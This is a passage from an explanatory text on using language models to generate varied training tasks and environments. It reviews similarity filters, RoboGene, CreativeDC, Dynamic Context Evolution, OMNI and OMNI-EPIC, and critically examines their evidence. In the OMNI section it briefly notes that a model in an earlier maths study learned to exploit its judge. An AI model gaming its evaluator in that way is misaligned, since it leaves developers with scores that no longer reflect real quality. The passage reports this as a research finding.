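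The resulting instructions were fairly varied. Wang and colleagues looked for each instruction's main verb and that verb's object. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the set, though about half of the instructions had no such verb and object. A similarity filter does not improve quality, however. In a sample of 200, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 54% had an instruction, input and answer that were all acceptable.

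### Why a filter alone is slow

A filter removes repeats from the output but doesn't change the generator's probabilities. Suppose a generator has 1,000 possible ideas and the filter recognises every repeat. One hundred common ideas share 90% of the probability equally, and 900 rare ideas share the other 10%. Once all the common ideas have appeared, each new output has at least a 90% chance of being a repeat that the filter discards.

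At first the filter rejects few proposals. After about 580 draws on average, every common idea has appeared, along with about 56 of the rare ones. From then on the filter rejects at least nine proposals in ten. Each rare idea has a probability of 0.1/900, or one in 9,000, so it takes 9,000 draws on average to appear. Collecting half of the rare ideas takes about 6,200 draws, and collecting all of them about 66,000.

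Steering changes the generator's probabilities. Suppose the prompt lists the common ideas as ones to avoid, and their combined share falls from 90% to 50%. Each rare idea now has a probability of one in 1,800, five times what it was before. The filter is still useful because half of the proposals are common ideas.

Whether the difference matters depends on the price of a draw. Lingo and Chhajer report a cost of about 50 US cents per 1,000 short texts, so 66,000 draws would cost about $33. A developer who wants short descriptions could pay for that many and discard most of them. But an idea with a probability of one in ten million would cost about $5,000 to find, and sampling can't find an idea that the generator never proposes under that prompt. Draws also cost more if each one includes a program and a test, unless the developer filters the description before asking for the rest.

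### Usage counts and failure reports in RoboGene

RoboGene, the robot-task system from the previous section, counts past tasks to favor the scenarios, objects and skills it has used least. Zhang and colleagues built it on GPT-4o and fixed lists of 8 scenarios, 1,137 objects and 118 skills. For each new task, the program picks the scenario with the fewest tasks so far. It keeps only objects whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.7 to the scenario's description, which prevents tasks like folding a microwave in a factory. It then takes a small set of the least used of these, selects skills in the same way, and puts both sets in the prompt. The counts go up only after a person approves the finished task.

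The counters account for much of RoboGene's coverage. When Zhang and colleagues removed them, coverage of skills fell from 91.5% to 50.0% and coverage of objects from 63.2% to 44.9%. The tasks stayed about as feasible, since human operators performing them by remote control succeeded in 98.7% of attempts, compared with 99.0% with the counters. A simpler version that drew evenly at random from the lists, without self-criticism or memory, covered 53.0% of the skills. One likely advantage of counting over random choice is that a skill the generator ignores stays at the front of the queue until a task uses it.

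Counting also corrected a preference for familiar places. Nearly 90% of the tasks GPT-4o wrote by itself took place in a home, kitchen or office, while no scenario accounted for more than 20% of RoboGene's tasks. The number of different objects in GPT-4o's tasks levelled off at about 350. RoboGene's tasks used 719.

RoboGene has a second archive, which stores failure reports. One task was to write the digit 2 on a whiteboard with a pair of fixed robot arms. Because the human operator faced the robot, the controls were mirrored, which made precise writing impossible. A language model condensed the operator's complaint into a guideline, and the program stored it with an embedding of the task. When the generator later proposed drawing an arrow with the same robot, the program retrieved the guideline by similarity, and the model changed the task to wiping the board.

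Such a memory could narrow the range of tasks, since wiping replaced drawing in this case. But overall skill coverage was 91.5% with the memory and 81.4% without it, and operators' success rose from 85.0% to 99.0%.

Zhang and colleagues also took 300 executable tasks from each of four sources, recorded 15 demonstrations of each task, and pre-trained a copy of the same robot control model on each set. After further training on five new tasks, they tested the models with changed objects, backgrounds, lighting and instructions. The model pre-trained on RoboGene's tasks succeeded in 40.2% of trials, compared with 19.0% for tasks designed by people, 17.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 15.8% for GPT-4o's. The sets differed in more than variety, so the result supports the whole system rather than the counters specifically. RoboGene is also limited to the objects and skills on its lists, and a person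 must add any new ones.

### More variety without an archive

A better prompt can increase variety even if it includes none of the generator's earlier tasks. Nguyen and colleagues studied Python exercises and propose CreativeDC, a prompt that splits the work into two stages within one call. In the first stage, the model works only from the theme, such as cooking, and lists unusual objects and situations related to it. In the second, it picks one and turns it into an exercise on the required programming concept. The separation is meant to keep the model from using the first idea that suits the concept.

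Qwen3-235B-A22B again wrote fifty exercises per theme and concept. CreativeDC raised the effective number of distinct usable exercises, measured by the Vendi score, from about 8 to about 12, and the number of groups that human experts found from about 9 to about 16. The experts also judged the CreativeDC exercise more novel in 97% of paired comparisons. Only three experts took part, each with a different theme but the same concept.

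In terms of the invented example, CreativeDC moves probability from common ideas to rare ones, but each call is still an independent draw, and fifty calls gave far fewer than fifty distinct exercises. A developer could combine the prompt with an archive, though Nguyen and colleagues did not test this.

### Dynamic Context Evolution

Dynamic Context Evolution, the method that Lingo and Chhajer propose, combines steering with two filters. It generates ideas in batches of five and repeats these steps for each batch:

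1. The program writes a prompt from the current archive. The prompt lists the ten most recently accepted ideas and five ideas from the most crowded regions as ones to avoid, and gives the number of ideas in each category.
2. The program adds one of four strategies, which it uses in rotation.
3. The generator writes five ideas. For each one it gives a category and an estimate of how likely the idea is to appear among all possible responses to the prompt.
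4. The program discards ideas with an estimate of 0.10 or more as too obvious.
5. It discards ideas whose embeddings have a similarity of 0.85 or more to any idea in the archive.
6. It stores the remaining ideas.

Gap targeting, one of the four strategies, lists the categories with the fewest ideas and calls for at least half of the batch to come from them. Another strategy lists assumptions behind recent ideas, such as that packaging is disposable, and instructs the generator to reverse them. A third prompts the generator for what someone from an unrelated industry, such as aerospace, would design. The last imposes an extreme constraint, such as working without electricity. The prompt calls for breadth in the first 40% of batches and for filling gaps after that.

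Lingo and Chhajer ran 200 batches with gpt-5-mini in each of three domains: concepts for sustainable packaging, exam questions in biology and computer science, and creative writing prompts. They measured collapse as the share of ideas in the last 50 batches that were near-duplicates of ideas in the first 50. Without an archive, this share was 4% for packaging, 8.4% for writing prompts, and 34% for exam questions. With Dynamic Context Evolution, it was 0% in all three domains.

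They also scored each batch by how surprising and how new its ideas were:

diversity score = (1/n) Σ_i (1 − P_i) · min_j (1 − s_ij)

P_i is the generator's estimate of how likely idea i is, and the second factor is the distance from idea i to the closest stored idea. An idea with an estimate of 0.03 and a similarity of 0.70 to its closest neighbour contributes 0.97 × 0.30 = 0.29. The ratio of the last batch's score to the first batch's score shows how well a method keeps finding new ideas.

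Lingo and Chhajer repeated the packaging experiment, removing parts of the method in turn to see which ones matter. They also counted clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups densely packed points and leaves out scattered ones. Each cluster had to contain at least five ideas.

| Method | Collapse | Diversity score retained | Clusters after 200 batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| No archive | 5.6% | 20.4% | 2 |
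| Obviousness filter | 3.2% | 22.4% | 14 |
| Obviousness and near-duplicate filters | 0% | 22.1% | 2 |
| Near-duplicate filter | 0% | 26.1% | 9 |
| Steering | 2.8% | 24.7% | 17 |
| Steering and near-duplicate filter | 0% | 25.8% | 19 |
| Full method | 0% | 23.6% | 18 |

The cluster counts come from single runs. The other figures are averages over two or three runs for the first three methods and the full method, and come from single runs for the rest.

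Lingo and Chhajer conclude that filtering and steering work best together. The near-duplicate filter alone reduced collapse to 0% but produced only 9 clusters, half as many as the full method. Steering alone produced 17 clusters but let some near-duplicates through. This agrees with the invented example, in which a filter removes repeats without making new ideas more likely.

The obviousness filter contributed little. Steering with only the near-duplicate filter did at least as well as the full method on every measure in the table. In the packaging and exam-question runs, the accepted ideas and the rejected near-duplicates account for all 1,000 candidates, so the obviousness filter rejected nothing at the default threshold. The generator was prompted for ideas with estimates below 0.10, and it labelled its ideas accordingly. In a run without that request, it gave 85% of its ideas an estimate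 of 0.10 or more. Those estimates were almost unrelated to how typical the ideas were. Their correlation with distance from the centre of all the ideas was −0.065.

The clearest evidence that steering through the prompt changed what the generators proposed is that the filter rejected fewer near-duplicates. With steering, the rejection rate for gpt-5-mini fell from 5.7% to 5.0% on packaging ideas and from 15.5% to 8.1% on exam questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced more near-duplicates, and steering cut its rejection rate on packaging from 30.1% to 11.0%. The drop was largest where repetition was worst, although each figure comes from one run.

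### Weaknesses in the evidence

The headline result of 0% collapse is largely true by construction. The filter rejects ideas with a similarity of 0.85 or more to a stored idea, and the collapse measure counts ideas with a similarity above 0.85 to an early one. The filter therefore removes the ideas that the measure would count, so any method with this filter scores 0%, whatever the generator produces.

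Lingo and Chhajer checked the result with a second embedding model, MiniLM, which the filter had not used. The full method still scored 0%, but the run without an archive scored only 0.8%, so there was hardly any collapse on packaging for the archive to prevent.

The number of rejections depends heavily on the threshold. In the packaging experiment, the full method rejected 131 ideas at a threshold of 0.80, 50 at 0.85, 6 at 0.90 and 1 at 0.95. In the run without an archive, new ideas had an average similarity of about 0.80 to their closest predecessor after 60 batches. The default threshold is therefore only slightly above the typical similarity, and many accepted ideas may be loose variations on earlier ones. The rejection rate was far below the nine in ten of the invented example, so 1,000 candidates were too few to show how well the method works once a generator has used up its common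 ideas.

The advantage in the retained diversity score may be due to chance. The full method kept 23.6% and the method without an archive kept 20.4% (p = 0.50). If the methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise about half the time. With three pairs of runs, a two-sided version of this test cannot give a p-value below 0.25, so no difference could have been significant. Changing when the prompt switches from breadth to filling gaps moved the score between 22.2% and 30.0% with no clear trend, which suggests that scores vary more between single runs than between methods.

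The ranking also changes with the embedding model. In one packaging run, the full method led 28.5% to 27.0% with the original embeddings, but the method without an archive led 32.7% to 28.7% with MiniLM. Lingo and Chhajer point out that a method with a low starting score can keep a larger share of it, so the share alone can make a repetitive generator look better than it is.

Even the full method kept only about a quarter of its initial diversity score. Part of this decline is unavoidable, because each stored idea makes it harder for the next one to be far from all the others. Late ideas passed the filter but were much closer to the ideas before them than the first ideas had been.

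The cluster counts are sensitive to the minimum cluster size. With a minimum of five ideas per cluster, the full method averaged 17.7 clusters over three runs and the method without an archive averaged 11.0. With a minimum of three, the full method averaged 19.7 and the method without an archive 32.7. Lingo and Chhajer suggest that the smaller minimum splits repetitive output into many small clusters. That is plausible, but it means that a higher count can indicate either more variety or more repetition, depending on the setting. Results without an archive also varied widely between runs, with 2, 14 and 17 clusters, while the full method produced 18, 18 and 17. The table's figure of 2 comes from the worst of the three runs without an archive.

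### 707 category labels

Gap targeting depends on categories, and Dynamic Context Evolution lets the generator invent them. The generator used 707 different labels for 950 accepted packaging ideas, or about 1.3 ideas per label. Nearly every category then looks underfilled, so a request to fill the emptiest ones gives the generator little direction. The labels had some meaning, since ideas with the same label had an average similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.41 between the centres of different categories. But the program did not merge labels that meant the same thing.

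Gap targeting performed worst of the four strategies. The program accepted 90.8% of its ideas and 98.0% of those from extreme constraints, which also had the highest diversity score. Lingo and Chhajer expected some of this difference, because gap targeting directs the generator to areas where it has few ideas. RoboGene counts items on fixed lists, so its labels don't multiply, but it can fill only gaps among the items someone thought to list.

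### A test on classifiers

Lingo and Chhajer also tested whether the more varied ideas made better training data. They trained DeBERTa-base, a small language model, to predict an idea's category from its text, and measured its F1 score, which combines how often its predictions are right with how many members of each category it finds. When each method had the same number of categories, Dynamic Context Evolution scored 19.3% on packaging and 14.2% on writing prompts, compared with 17.1% and 13.2% for generation without an archive. On exam questions, it scored 12.7%, compared with 83.8% without an archive.

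Lingo and Chhajer blame the loss on the size of the training set. They dropped categories with fewer than ten examples, and the varied questions were spread over so many labels that only 54 remained for training, compared with 355 from the repetitive set. Loosening the near-duplicate threshold to 0.90 raised the number to 164 and the score to 44.9%. On packaging, however, with no limit on the number of categories, the score fell from 30.5% to 14.2% under the looser threshold.

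All of these scores are hard to interpret because each classifier was tested on different questions, held out from its own method's output and labeled by that method. A repetitive set makes the test easier, because the training questions are likely to include near-copies of the test questions. The score of 83.8% on repetitive exam questions may therefore reflect the repetition itself. A fairer comparison would use the same test questions and labels for every method.

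## Interestingness judged by a language model: OMNI

A near-duplicate filter can establish that a new task differs from the stored ones, but not that it is worth an agent's time. Developers can assess both with a *model of interestingness*, a language model that acts as a judge. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed the idea in *OMNI* and tested it in three simulated worlds. In two of these, the tasks come from a fixed list, and the judge influences how often an agent practises each one. In the third, GPT-4 also writes the tasks.

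### Learning progress and trivial variants

An agent gains little from practising tasks it has mastered or tasks far beyond it. One way to find the tasks in between is to track *learning progress*, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. The success rate stays near 100% on a mastered task and at 0% on an impossible one, so neither shows progress.

Learning progress counts every improvement equally. Suppose a robot has learned to push a crate through a doorway 100 centimetres wide. If the doorway is narrowed to 95 centimetres, the robot's success rate drops a little and recovers with practice, which registers as learning progress. The same can happen at 90 centimetres, with a heavier crate, or with a crate of another colour. Zhang and colleagues give the example of an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. Trivial variants vastly outnumber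 new kinds of task, so they can take up most of the training even if each one shows no more progress than a new kind of task would.

### The argument for a model as judge

The case for OMNI has four steps:

1. Fixed formulas for novelty or interest give bad results once a system optimises for them.
2. People recognise an interesting task when they see one, even though they cannot define what makes it interesting.
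3. Language models have picked up this judgement from human writing.
4. A language model should therefore judge which tasks are interesting.

The claim about formulas is an application of Goodhart's law, which Zhang and colleagues cite in Marilyn Strathern's wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a search that maximises a novelty score may produce many trivial solutions that differ only superficially. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, describe another well-known failure. An agent rewarded for seeing things it failed to predict will watch television static indefinitely because noise is always unpredictable, even though the agent learns nothing from it.

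But researchers have answered such failures with better formulas. Learning progress, for example, gives no lasting reward for watching static, because practice doesn't improve the learner's predictions of it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber favour compression progress, the reduction in the bits needed to describe the learner's model together with its data. The failures of earlier formulas don't prove that every formula will fail, and OMNI still uses a formula to decide which tasks are learnable.

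Herrmann and Schmidhuber acknowledge a practical drawback of formulas of this kind, which is that they can measure progress only after training. A language model can judge a task beforehand. Herrmann and Schmidhuber instead propose predicting future progress from past progress. They prove, in an abstract setting, that expected progress falls exponentially with the time since the last breakthrough, and they confirm the trend on three very simple kinds of computing system. Whether it holds for agents and generated tasks is an open question.

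Relying on human judgement assumes that an agent should learn what interests people. Herrmann and Schmidhuber object to OMNI on this point because people and current AI systems learn differently and start from different knowledge, so a task that would teach a person something may teach an agent nothing, and vice versa. They add that a language model has no special insight into what it could learn next. In areas that people have not explored, it is unclear how well the model could tell a promising direction from a dead end.

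Whether language models have absorbed human judgements of interest is an empirical question. Zhang and colleagues did not compare their judge with human raters, but others have since made such comparisons, with mixed results described at the end of this section.

Goodhart's law also applies to a language model's verdict, because that verdict is a measure too. Zhang and colleagues accept this. They expect that the judge might stop being a good guide to interest if developers fine-tuned a generator to produce tasks it rates as interesting, and they propose retraining the judge regularly on human feedback. Something similar happened in Lee and colleagues' study of maths solutions, described earlier, where the model learned to exploit its judge. OMNI avoids most of this risk because it does not train any model to score well with the judge. Some of the risk returns when a system writes many tasks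 and keeps only those that pass, as *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) does with a second judge that screens each finished task. The overall argument assumes that a language model is harder to exploit than a formula, which is plausible, but the OMNI experiments do not test it.

### How OMNI chooses what to practise

To measure learning progress, Zhang and colleagues extend a method that Kanitscheider and colleagues developed for Minecraft in 2021. The program tests the agent on every task at regular intervals and makes four calculations for each task.

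It begins by correcting for luck. If t_eval is the agent's success rate and t_rdn is the rate achieved by random actions, the corrected rate is

t_norm = (t_eval − t_rdn) / (1 − t_rdn)

If random actions solve a task 20% of the time and the agent solves it 60% of the time, the corrected success rate is 0.5. In Crafter, the first of the three worlds, agents learned more tasks with this correction than without it.

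The program then updates two moving averages, one of which lags behind the other:

p_recent ← 0.1 · t_norm + 0.9 · p_recent

p_gradual ← 0.1 · p_recent + 0.9 · p_gradual

It passes both through a function that magnifies differences between low success rates:

f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

Learning progress is the gap between the two results:

LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|

Suppose an agent's corrected success rate on a task jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there. After two tests, the averages are 0.095 and 0.014, and learning progress is 0.37. After ten tests, the averages are 0.33 and 0.15, and learning progress is 0.20. After fifty tests, both averages are close to 0.5, and learning progress is about 0.005. The agent therefore practises the task heavily while it is improving and then moves on. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the gap, a falling success rate also counts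 as learning progress, so the agent returns to tasks it is forgetting.

The function f makes a rise in success rate from 0.1 to 0.2 count about 13 times as much as a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues emphasize tasks with low success rates because these are more likely to be new to the agent and give it few successes to learn from. Finally, the program converts learning progress into sampling weights, with most of the weight on the tasks that show the most progress.

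The judge then sorts the tasks into interesting and boring. The program takes the unlabeled task with the highest success rate, labels it interesting, and lists it in the prompt as something the agent does well. The language model then labels as boring any remaining tasks that are boring in comparison, and the program repeats both steps until every task has a label. If "collect wood" comes first, the model should label "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood" as boring, so the program would next pick a different task, such as "place table".

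The program multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001 and rescales all the weights to sum to one. With 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks that all show equal progress, boring tasks would take up 86% of the practice without the judge and 0.6% with it.

### Results in Crafter and BabyAI

Crafter is a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent gathers materials and makes tools. Many tasks depend on others, as when making an iron pickaxe requires earlier tools and materials. Zhang and colleagues removed the need to find food and fight monsters, then treated the game's 15 remaining tasks as interesting. They added 90 boring tasks that repeat these in larger numbers, such as "collect 7 coal", and 1,023 impossible tasks on which the agent's success rate was always zero. They used GPT-3 to judge which tasks were interesting.

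BabyAI is a grid of small rooms with coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. A task is a sequence of one to five instructions of four types, such as going to an object or opening a door, which gives 1,364 possible sequences. GPT-4 judged which tasks were interesting.

The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs. It includes AI2-THOR, the kitchen simulator where GPT-4 also wrote the tasks. A task counts as learned if the agent succeeds at least 20% of the time in Crafter and BabyAI, or 60% in AI2-THOR.

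| Tasks | Uniform sampling | Learning progress | OMNI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter, interesting and boring (105) | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter, interesting only (15) | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| BabyAI (1,364) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR (no fixed number) | 0 | 2 | 13 |

Uniform sampling is a weak baseline in Crafter because it spends about 91% of practice on impossible tasks, so comparing OMNI with learning progress alone is more informative. Adding the language-model judge raised the average success rate on interesting tasks from 52% to 78%. OMNI's agents also learned roughly 68 of the boring tasks, compared with about 46 for learning progress, although they hardly practised them. This suggests that most of the repeats were redundant, because the skill carried over from the basic task.

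In BabyAI, the judge doubled the number of tasks learned, but only to 8 of 1,364 (0.6%). The average success rate over all tasks rose from 0.59% to 0.75%. Zhang and colleagues point out that BabyAI is very hard for agents that learn without demonstrations. On tasks of one or two instructions, OMNI's average success rate was close to 16%.

These results are weaker evidence that the judge relied on a human sense of interest, because both models may have done little more than follow the examples in their prompts. The Crafter prompt includes three worked examples. In one, the player can already make two iron pickaxes, and the sample answer labels making one, two or three iron pickaxes as boring and everything else on the list as interesting. This example gave GPT-3 the same rule that separated boring tasks from interesting ones in the test. The BabyAI prompt includes sample reasoning that treats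 recombinations of mastered tasks as uninteresting.

### Oracle, compounds and synonyms

To check the judge's accuracy, Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a hand-written rule they call an oracle. The oracle labels the 15 chosen tasks in Crafter and all single-instruction tasks in BabyAI as interesting. Agents trained with the language model did about as well as those trained with the oracle, and all but one of the differences were statistically insignificant. The oracle contains no ratings from independent people, so the match shows that the models reproduced the researchers' own division of the tasks.

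Zhang and colleagues also tried two other kinds of boring task in Crafter, with shorter training runs. One kind combined two interesting tasks, as in "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". There were 105 of these compounds alongside the 90 repeats. Agents learned 67 tasks with learning progress, 96 with OMNI and 101 with the oracle. The published Crafter prompt has no compound examples, so this result is better evidence that GPT-3 could recognise redundancy without seeing the pattern first.

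OMNI also compared GPT-3 with a much simpler judge, which embedded the task descriptions, grouped them into clusters, and treated tasks in the same cluster as repeats. This judge did as well as GPT-3 when the boring tasks were numerical repeats, so a fixed measure of distance would have been enough for the main Crafter experiment. It did significantly worse once compound tasks were added. Embedding distance can rate "collect wood and stone" as newer than "collect coal", because "collect coal" is worded almost like "collect wood". But an agent that can already collect wood and stone has more to learn from collecting coal.

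The other boring tasks were synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled them as boring, which would be right for a learner that understands English. But these agents received each task as a set of arbitrary word codes, so they had to learn separately that "gather" and "collect" meant the same. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's objection would predict this kind of error. OMNI's agents learned 307 tasks, hardly more than the 302 with learning progress alone, while the oracle's agents learned 389. When Zhang and colleagues added to the prompt that the agent had no knowledge of language, the number rose to 393. In preliminary trials, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also revised their labels after analysing the agent's success rates on the synonyms, so a person might not need to spot such errors.

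In all these experiments the tasks already existed, and the boring ones were repeats, compounds or synonyms of the interesting ones, so the judge could do well by recognising redundancy. The experiments don't show whether a language model can pick the more promising of two new tasks or invent a new kind of task.

### Tasks written by GPT-4 in a simulated kitchen

OMNI comes closer to inventing tasks in AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D kitchen simulation where an agent can move around and pick up, open, slice or fill objects. GPT-4 received a list of tasks the agent did well and a list of those it had tried but could not yet do, and suggested three new tasks that should be both learnable and interesting. It described each task in words and as a sequence of kitchen states, so that a program could check whether the agent had succeeded. The learning-progress formula then determined how often the agent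 practised each task in the growing collection.

In one example, the agent could find an apple, a knife and a potato but could not pick up the apple or open the fridge. GPT-4 proposed slicing the potato with the knife, picking up the knife, and finding the coffee machine. The prompt contained no worked examples, but it listed the 43 objects in the kitchen and 11 properties they could have, such as being open or sliced. GPT-4 could therefore combine these objects and properties without inventing a new kind of object or goal.

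OMNI's agents learned 13 tasks and the learning-progress agents learned 2, but much of this gap probably comes from differences in task difficulty. The comparison methods drew their tasks from random states of the kitchen, with up to ten steps in sequence. One task combined breaking an egg, moving a potato to the sink and slicing some bread. GPT-4 received a description of what the agent could do and instructions to avoid tasks that were too hard. Zhang and colleagues did not run a version in which GPT-4 proposed learnable tasks without regard to interestingness, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of interestingness from that of suitable difficulty. They also tested agents only on tasks that had come up during training, and did not measure the variety of the tasks, for example by coverage or the Vendi score.

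### An independent reproduction

Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), in *Syllabus*, reimplemented OMNI and the learning-progress method in a software library and matched the original code's success rates in Crafter. They also tried a simpler rule that samples tasks in proportion to their learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This rule did significantly better than learning progress, but combining it with OMNI's judge did not work well. The benefit of a judge therefore seems to depend on the sampling method it is added to, and part of OMNI's advantage in Crafter may reflect weaknesses in learning progress.

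Sullivan and colleagues could run OMNI only in Crafter. Tasks in their other games were randomly generated levels identified by a number, and a language model cannot judge how interesting a level is from its number. OMNI therefore works only for tasks with a meaningful description. The team also found that most methods for choosing tasks did poorly outside the games in which they were first tested, so the Crafter results may not carry over to other settings.

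### Whether models and people agree

Several later studies have compared language models' judgements of what is interesting with people's. They provide evidence about whether the models have learned what people find interesting, but they don't measure whether an agent learns more from the tasks people prefer.

A model's rate of agreement with people can overstate how well it judges interestingness. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), people and GPT-4o mostly agreed on whether an image was interesting, but in nearly all of those cases both had called the image interesting. A judge that almost always answered yes would agree with people just as often but would be useless as a filter.

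*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared models' ratings with people's on 121 two-player board games, most of them new variants of tic-tac-toe. Before playing each game, about 20 people rated on a scale how much fun it would be. Models that answered directly matched these ratings poorly. Models that reasoned first did better, though more advanced ones were not consistently closer to people. For some games, people's ratings split into two groups, and most models did not reproduce this split. The difference between answering directly and reasoning first matters for OMNI because its Crafter judge answered true or false directly, while its BabyAI judge reasoned first.

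*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) reports that a formula based on features of simulated play predicted people's ratings of fun better than most language models that judged the games from descriptions. o1 was a partial exception.

The results for maths problems are more favourable. In *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025), 63 people with college maths experience and 12 language models rated competition problems for interest from 0 to 100. Each model's average ratings accounted for between 48% and 78% of the variation in people's average ratings. Average ratings from one half of the people accounted for 72% of the variation in the other half's, so the best models were about as close to the group as could be expected. However, the study used only 18 problems, including a control, "What is 28 + 13?", on which agreement is easy.

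The models did worse at matching the spread of human opinion. Mishra and colleagues measured how far one group's ratings would have to move, on average, to match the distribution of another's. The distance between two halves of the human group was 9.5 points, while GPT-5 was 21.2 points from the human ratings and o3 was 21.9. The closest single model was the much smaller Mistral 7B, at 12.4. A mixture of ratings from four models was 9.1 points away, so a developer who wants a judge with a human range of tastes might combine several models.

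The models' interest ratings also tracked difficulty more closely than people's did. Difficulty accounted for an average of 47% of the variation in one person's interest ratings, but at least 90% for reasoning models. This is a problem for a system like OMNI, which already measures difficulty through the agent's success rate and needs the judge to assess something other than difficulty. OMNI does prompt the judge to compare tasks with those the agent has mastered, which may reduce the effect.

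Agreement was weakest on problems that language models had written. Mishra and colleagues had three models write 90 problems, removed the invalid ones, and collected ratings from another 30 people. People found many of the problems interesting, with average ratings of about 59 to 63 for each of the three models. But even GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that agreed most closely with people on these problems, had a correlation of only 0.336 with their ratings (p = 0.109), or about 11% of the variation. Models that agreed with people on human-written problems were no more likely to agree with them on these. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the two sets of problems may differ in kind, since they formed separate groups on a map of their embeddings. The generated problems may also have been harder to rank because the models had aimed to make all of them interesting. A judge in a task generator must also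 choose among tasks that a language model wrote to be interesting.

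## New environments written in code: OMNI-EPIC

The OMNI experiments drew tasks from fixed lists or from combinations of objects and properties in one simulated kitchen. In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes the program for each new environment, including its objects, reward and success check. Maxence Faldor, Jenny Zhang, Antoine Cully and Jeff Clune released the system in 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They used Claude 3 Opus to propose tasks and write code, and GPT-4o to judge whether the tasks were interesting.

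The learner is a simulated R2D2, the robot from Star Wars. It can drive forwards or backwards, turn left or right, jump, or do nothing. All the environments run in PyBullet, a physics simulator.

### One bridge task, step by step

Faldor and colleagues describe one run in detail, and several of its tasks involve bridges. In one of the seed tasks they supplied, the robot crosses a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps. In task 1, which the system generated, the bridge has five segments that rise and fall. Task 4 combines gaps with moving segments.

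To make a new task, the program picks a stored task at random. It then retrieves the stored tasks with the most similar embeddings, up to five that agents have solved and up to five that they have failed. Each embedding covers a task's description and code, and both go into the prompt.

Claude 3 Opus then proposes one new task in words. Under the prompt's instructions, the task should be interesting and learnable, given which tasks agents have solved and failed so far. For task 4, it described two platforms joined by six moving segments, each 3 metres long, with 1-metre gaps between them.

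Claude 3 Opus next turns the description into a Python program that builds the world, moves the segments and calculates the reward. In task 4, the reward at each time step is

reward = b + (d_before − d_after) / Δt

Here b is 1 if the robot is above the surface of the platforms and −1 otherwise, d is its distance from the far platform, and Δt is the length of the time step. The fraction is the robot's speed towards the far platform, so a robot that drives along the bridge at 2 metres per second earns 3 per step.

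If the program crashes, the model receives the error message and tries to fix the code, up to five times. If the code still doesn't run, the system drops the task.

GPT-4o then compares the finished task with the ten most similar stored tasks and decides whether it is interesting. This comparison can catch repeats of tasks that were missing from the proposal prompt, because the program now searches for neighbours of the new task rather than of the random pick. If GPT-4o finds the task uninteresting, the system discards it before training.

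If the task passes, an agent trains on it by trial and error for 2 million time steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics processors. The agent starts as a copy of one that solved a similar stored task. For task 4, this was the agent from task 1.

A function in the environment program then checks whether the agent has succeeded. After a failure, a language model can revise the environment, for example by changing the reward or simplifying the world. The experiments allowed one revision per task. Finally, OMNI-EPIC stores the task as solved or failed. The agent solved task 4, so later prompts could present it as something the robot can do.

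### Why the prompt shows similar tasks

Faldor and colleagues showed the generator similar tasks, rather than ones as different from each other as possible, so that it could use them as stepping stones. For example, an agent that can cross gaps and time its jumps onto moving segments has a fair chance of learning to do both at once. The researchers also suggest that showing the generator only part of the archive may help its creativity, as artists and scientists sometimes benefit from not knowing everything that came before.

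The generator uses failed tasks to gauge what is still too hard. In task 9, the agent failed to push a box across a moving bridge. Three later tasks involved crossing platforms without pushing anything. After the agent failed to get through an obstacle course in task 12, the generator proposed a course with the same goal and fewer obstacles.

Faldor and colleagues tested these choices by changing the prompt and counting how many tasks agents learned:

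| Prompt | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Standard | 16 |
| Solved examples only | 7 |
| Examples drawn at random from the archive | 5 |
| No mention of learnability | 0 |

Without failed examples, the generator proposed tasks similar to ones the agent had already failed. The result for the prompt without learnability is harder to interpret because that prompt also called for rich environments with many diverse objects, which would probably make tasks harder anyway. Each result appears to come from a single run.

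These tests measured how many tasks the agent learned and did not compare how varied the proposed tasks were. They suggest that similar examples help keep tasks learnable for the agent, but random examples may well produce more varied tasks that are harder to learn.

Failed examples can also narrow the range of generated tasks. After task 9, the platform tasks no longer involved pushing objects across platforms, much as wiping a whiteboard replaced drawing on it in RoboGene. Avoiding a type of task is reasonable if the robot can't do it, but an agent can also fail because the reward is misleading or the code is faulty. The generator may then avoid tasks that the agent could have learned.

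Faldor and colleagues also tested whether training on solved tasks helps agents learn new ones. They ran OMNI-EPIC five times, for 25 tasks each, and compared its agents with agents that started from scratch on the same tasks. The median share of tasks learned was 63.2% with earlier training (confidence interval 42.1% to 69.5%) and 36.8% without it (31.6% to 53.7%). The intervals overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

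### Two hundred tasks without training

At an hour per task, training on 200 tasks would take more than eight days. For their longest run, Faldor and colleagues skipped training and counted every task as solved. They ran the loop for 200 iterations, leaving out tasks whose code never worked.

The generated tasks look varied. Faldor and colleagues picked examples by hand to show the spread, including clearing a construction site, serving tables in a busy restaurant, dodging foam balls, and kicking a ball past a moving goalkeeper. They also plotted the task embeddings on a map and found regions for kicking balls into goals, delivering objects, and travelling over platforms or rough ground.

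The OMNI-EPIC paper also points out that the seed tasks had no moving objects, while many generated tasks had moving platforms, levers and buttons. However, some of these ideas may have come from the generator's prompt. The prompt has a place for sample environments, and one of the published samples contains a boat that moves when the robot presses a button. The prompt also tells the model to be specific about how moving objects move.

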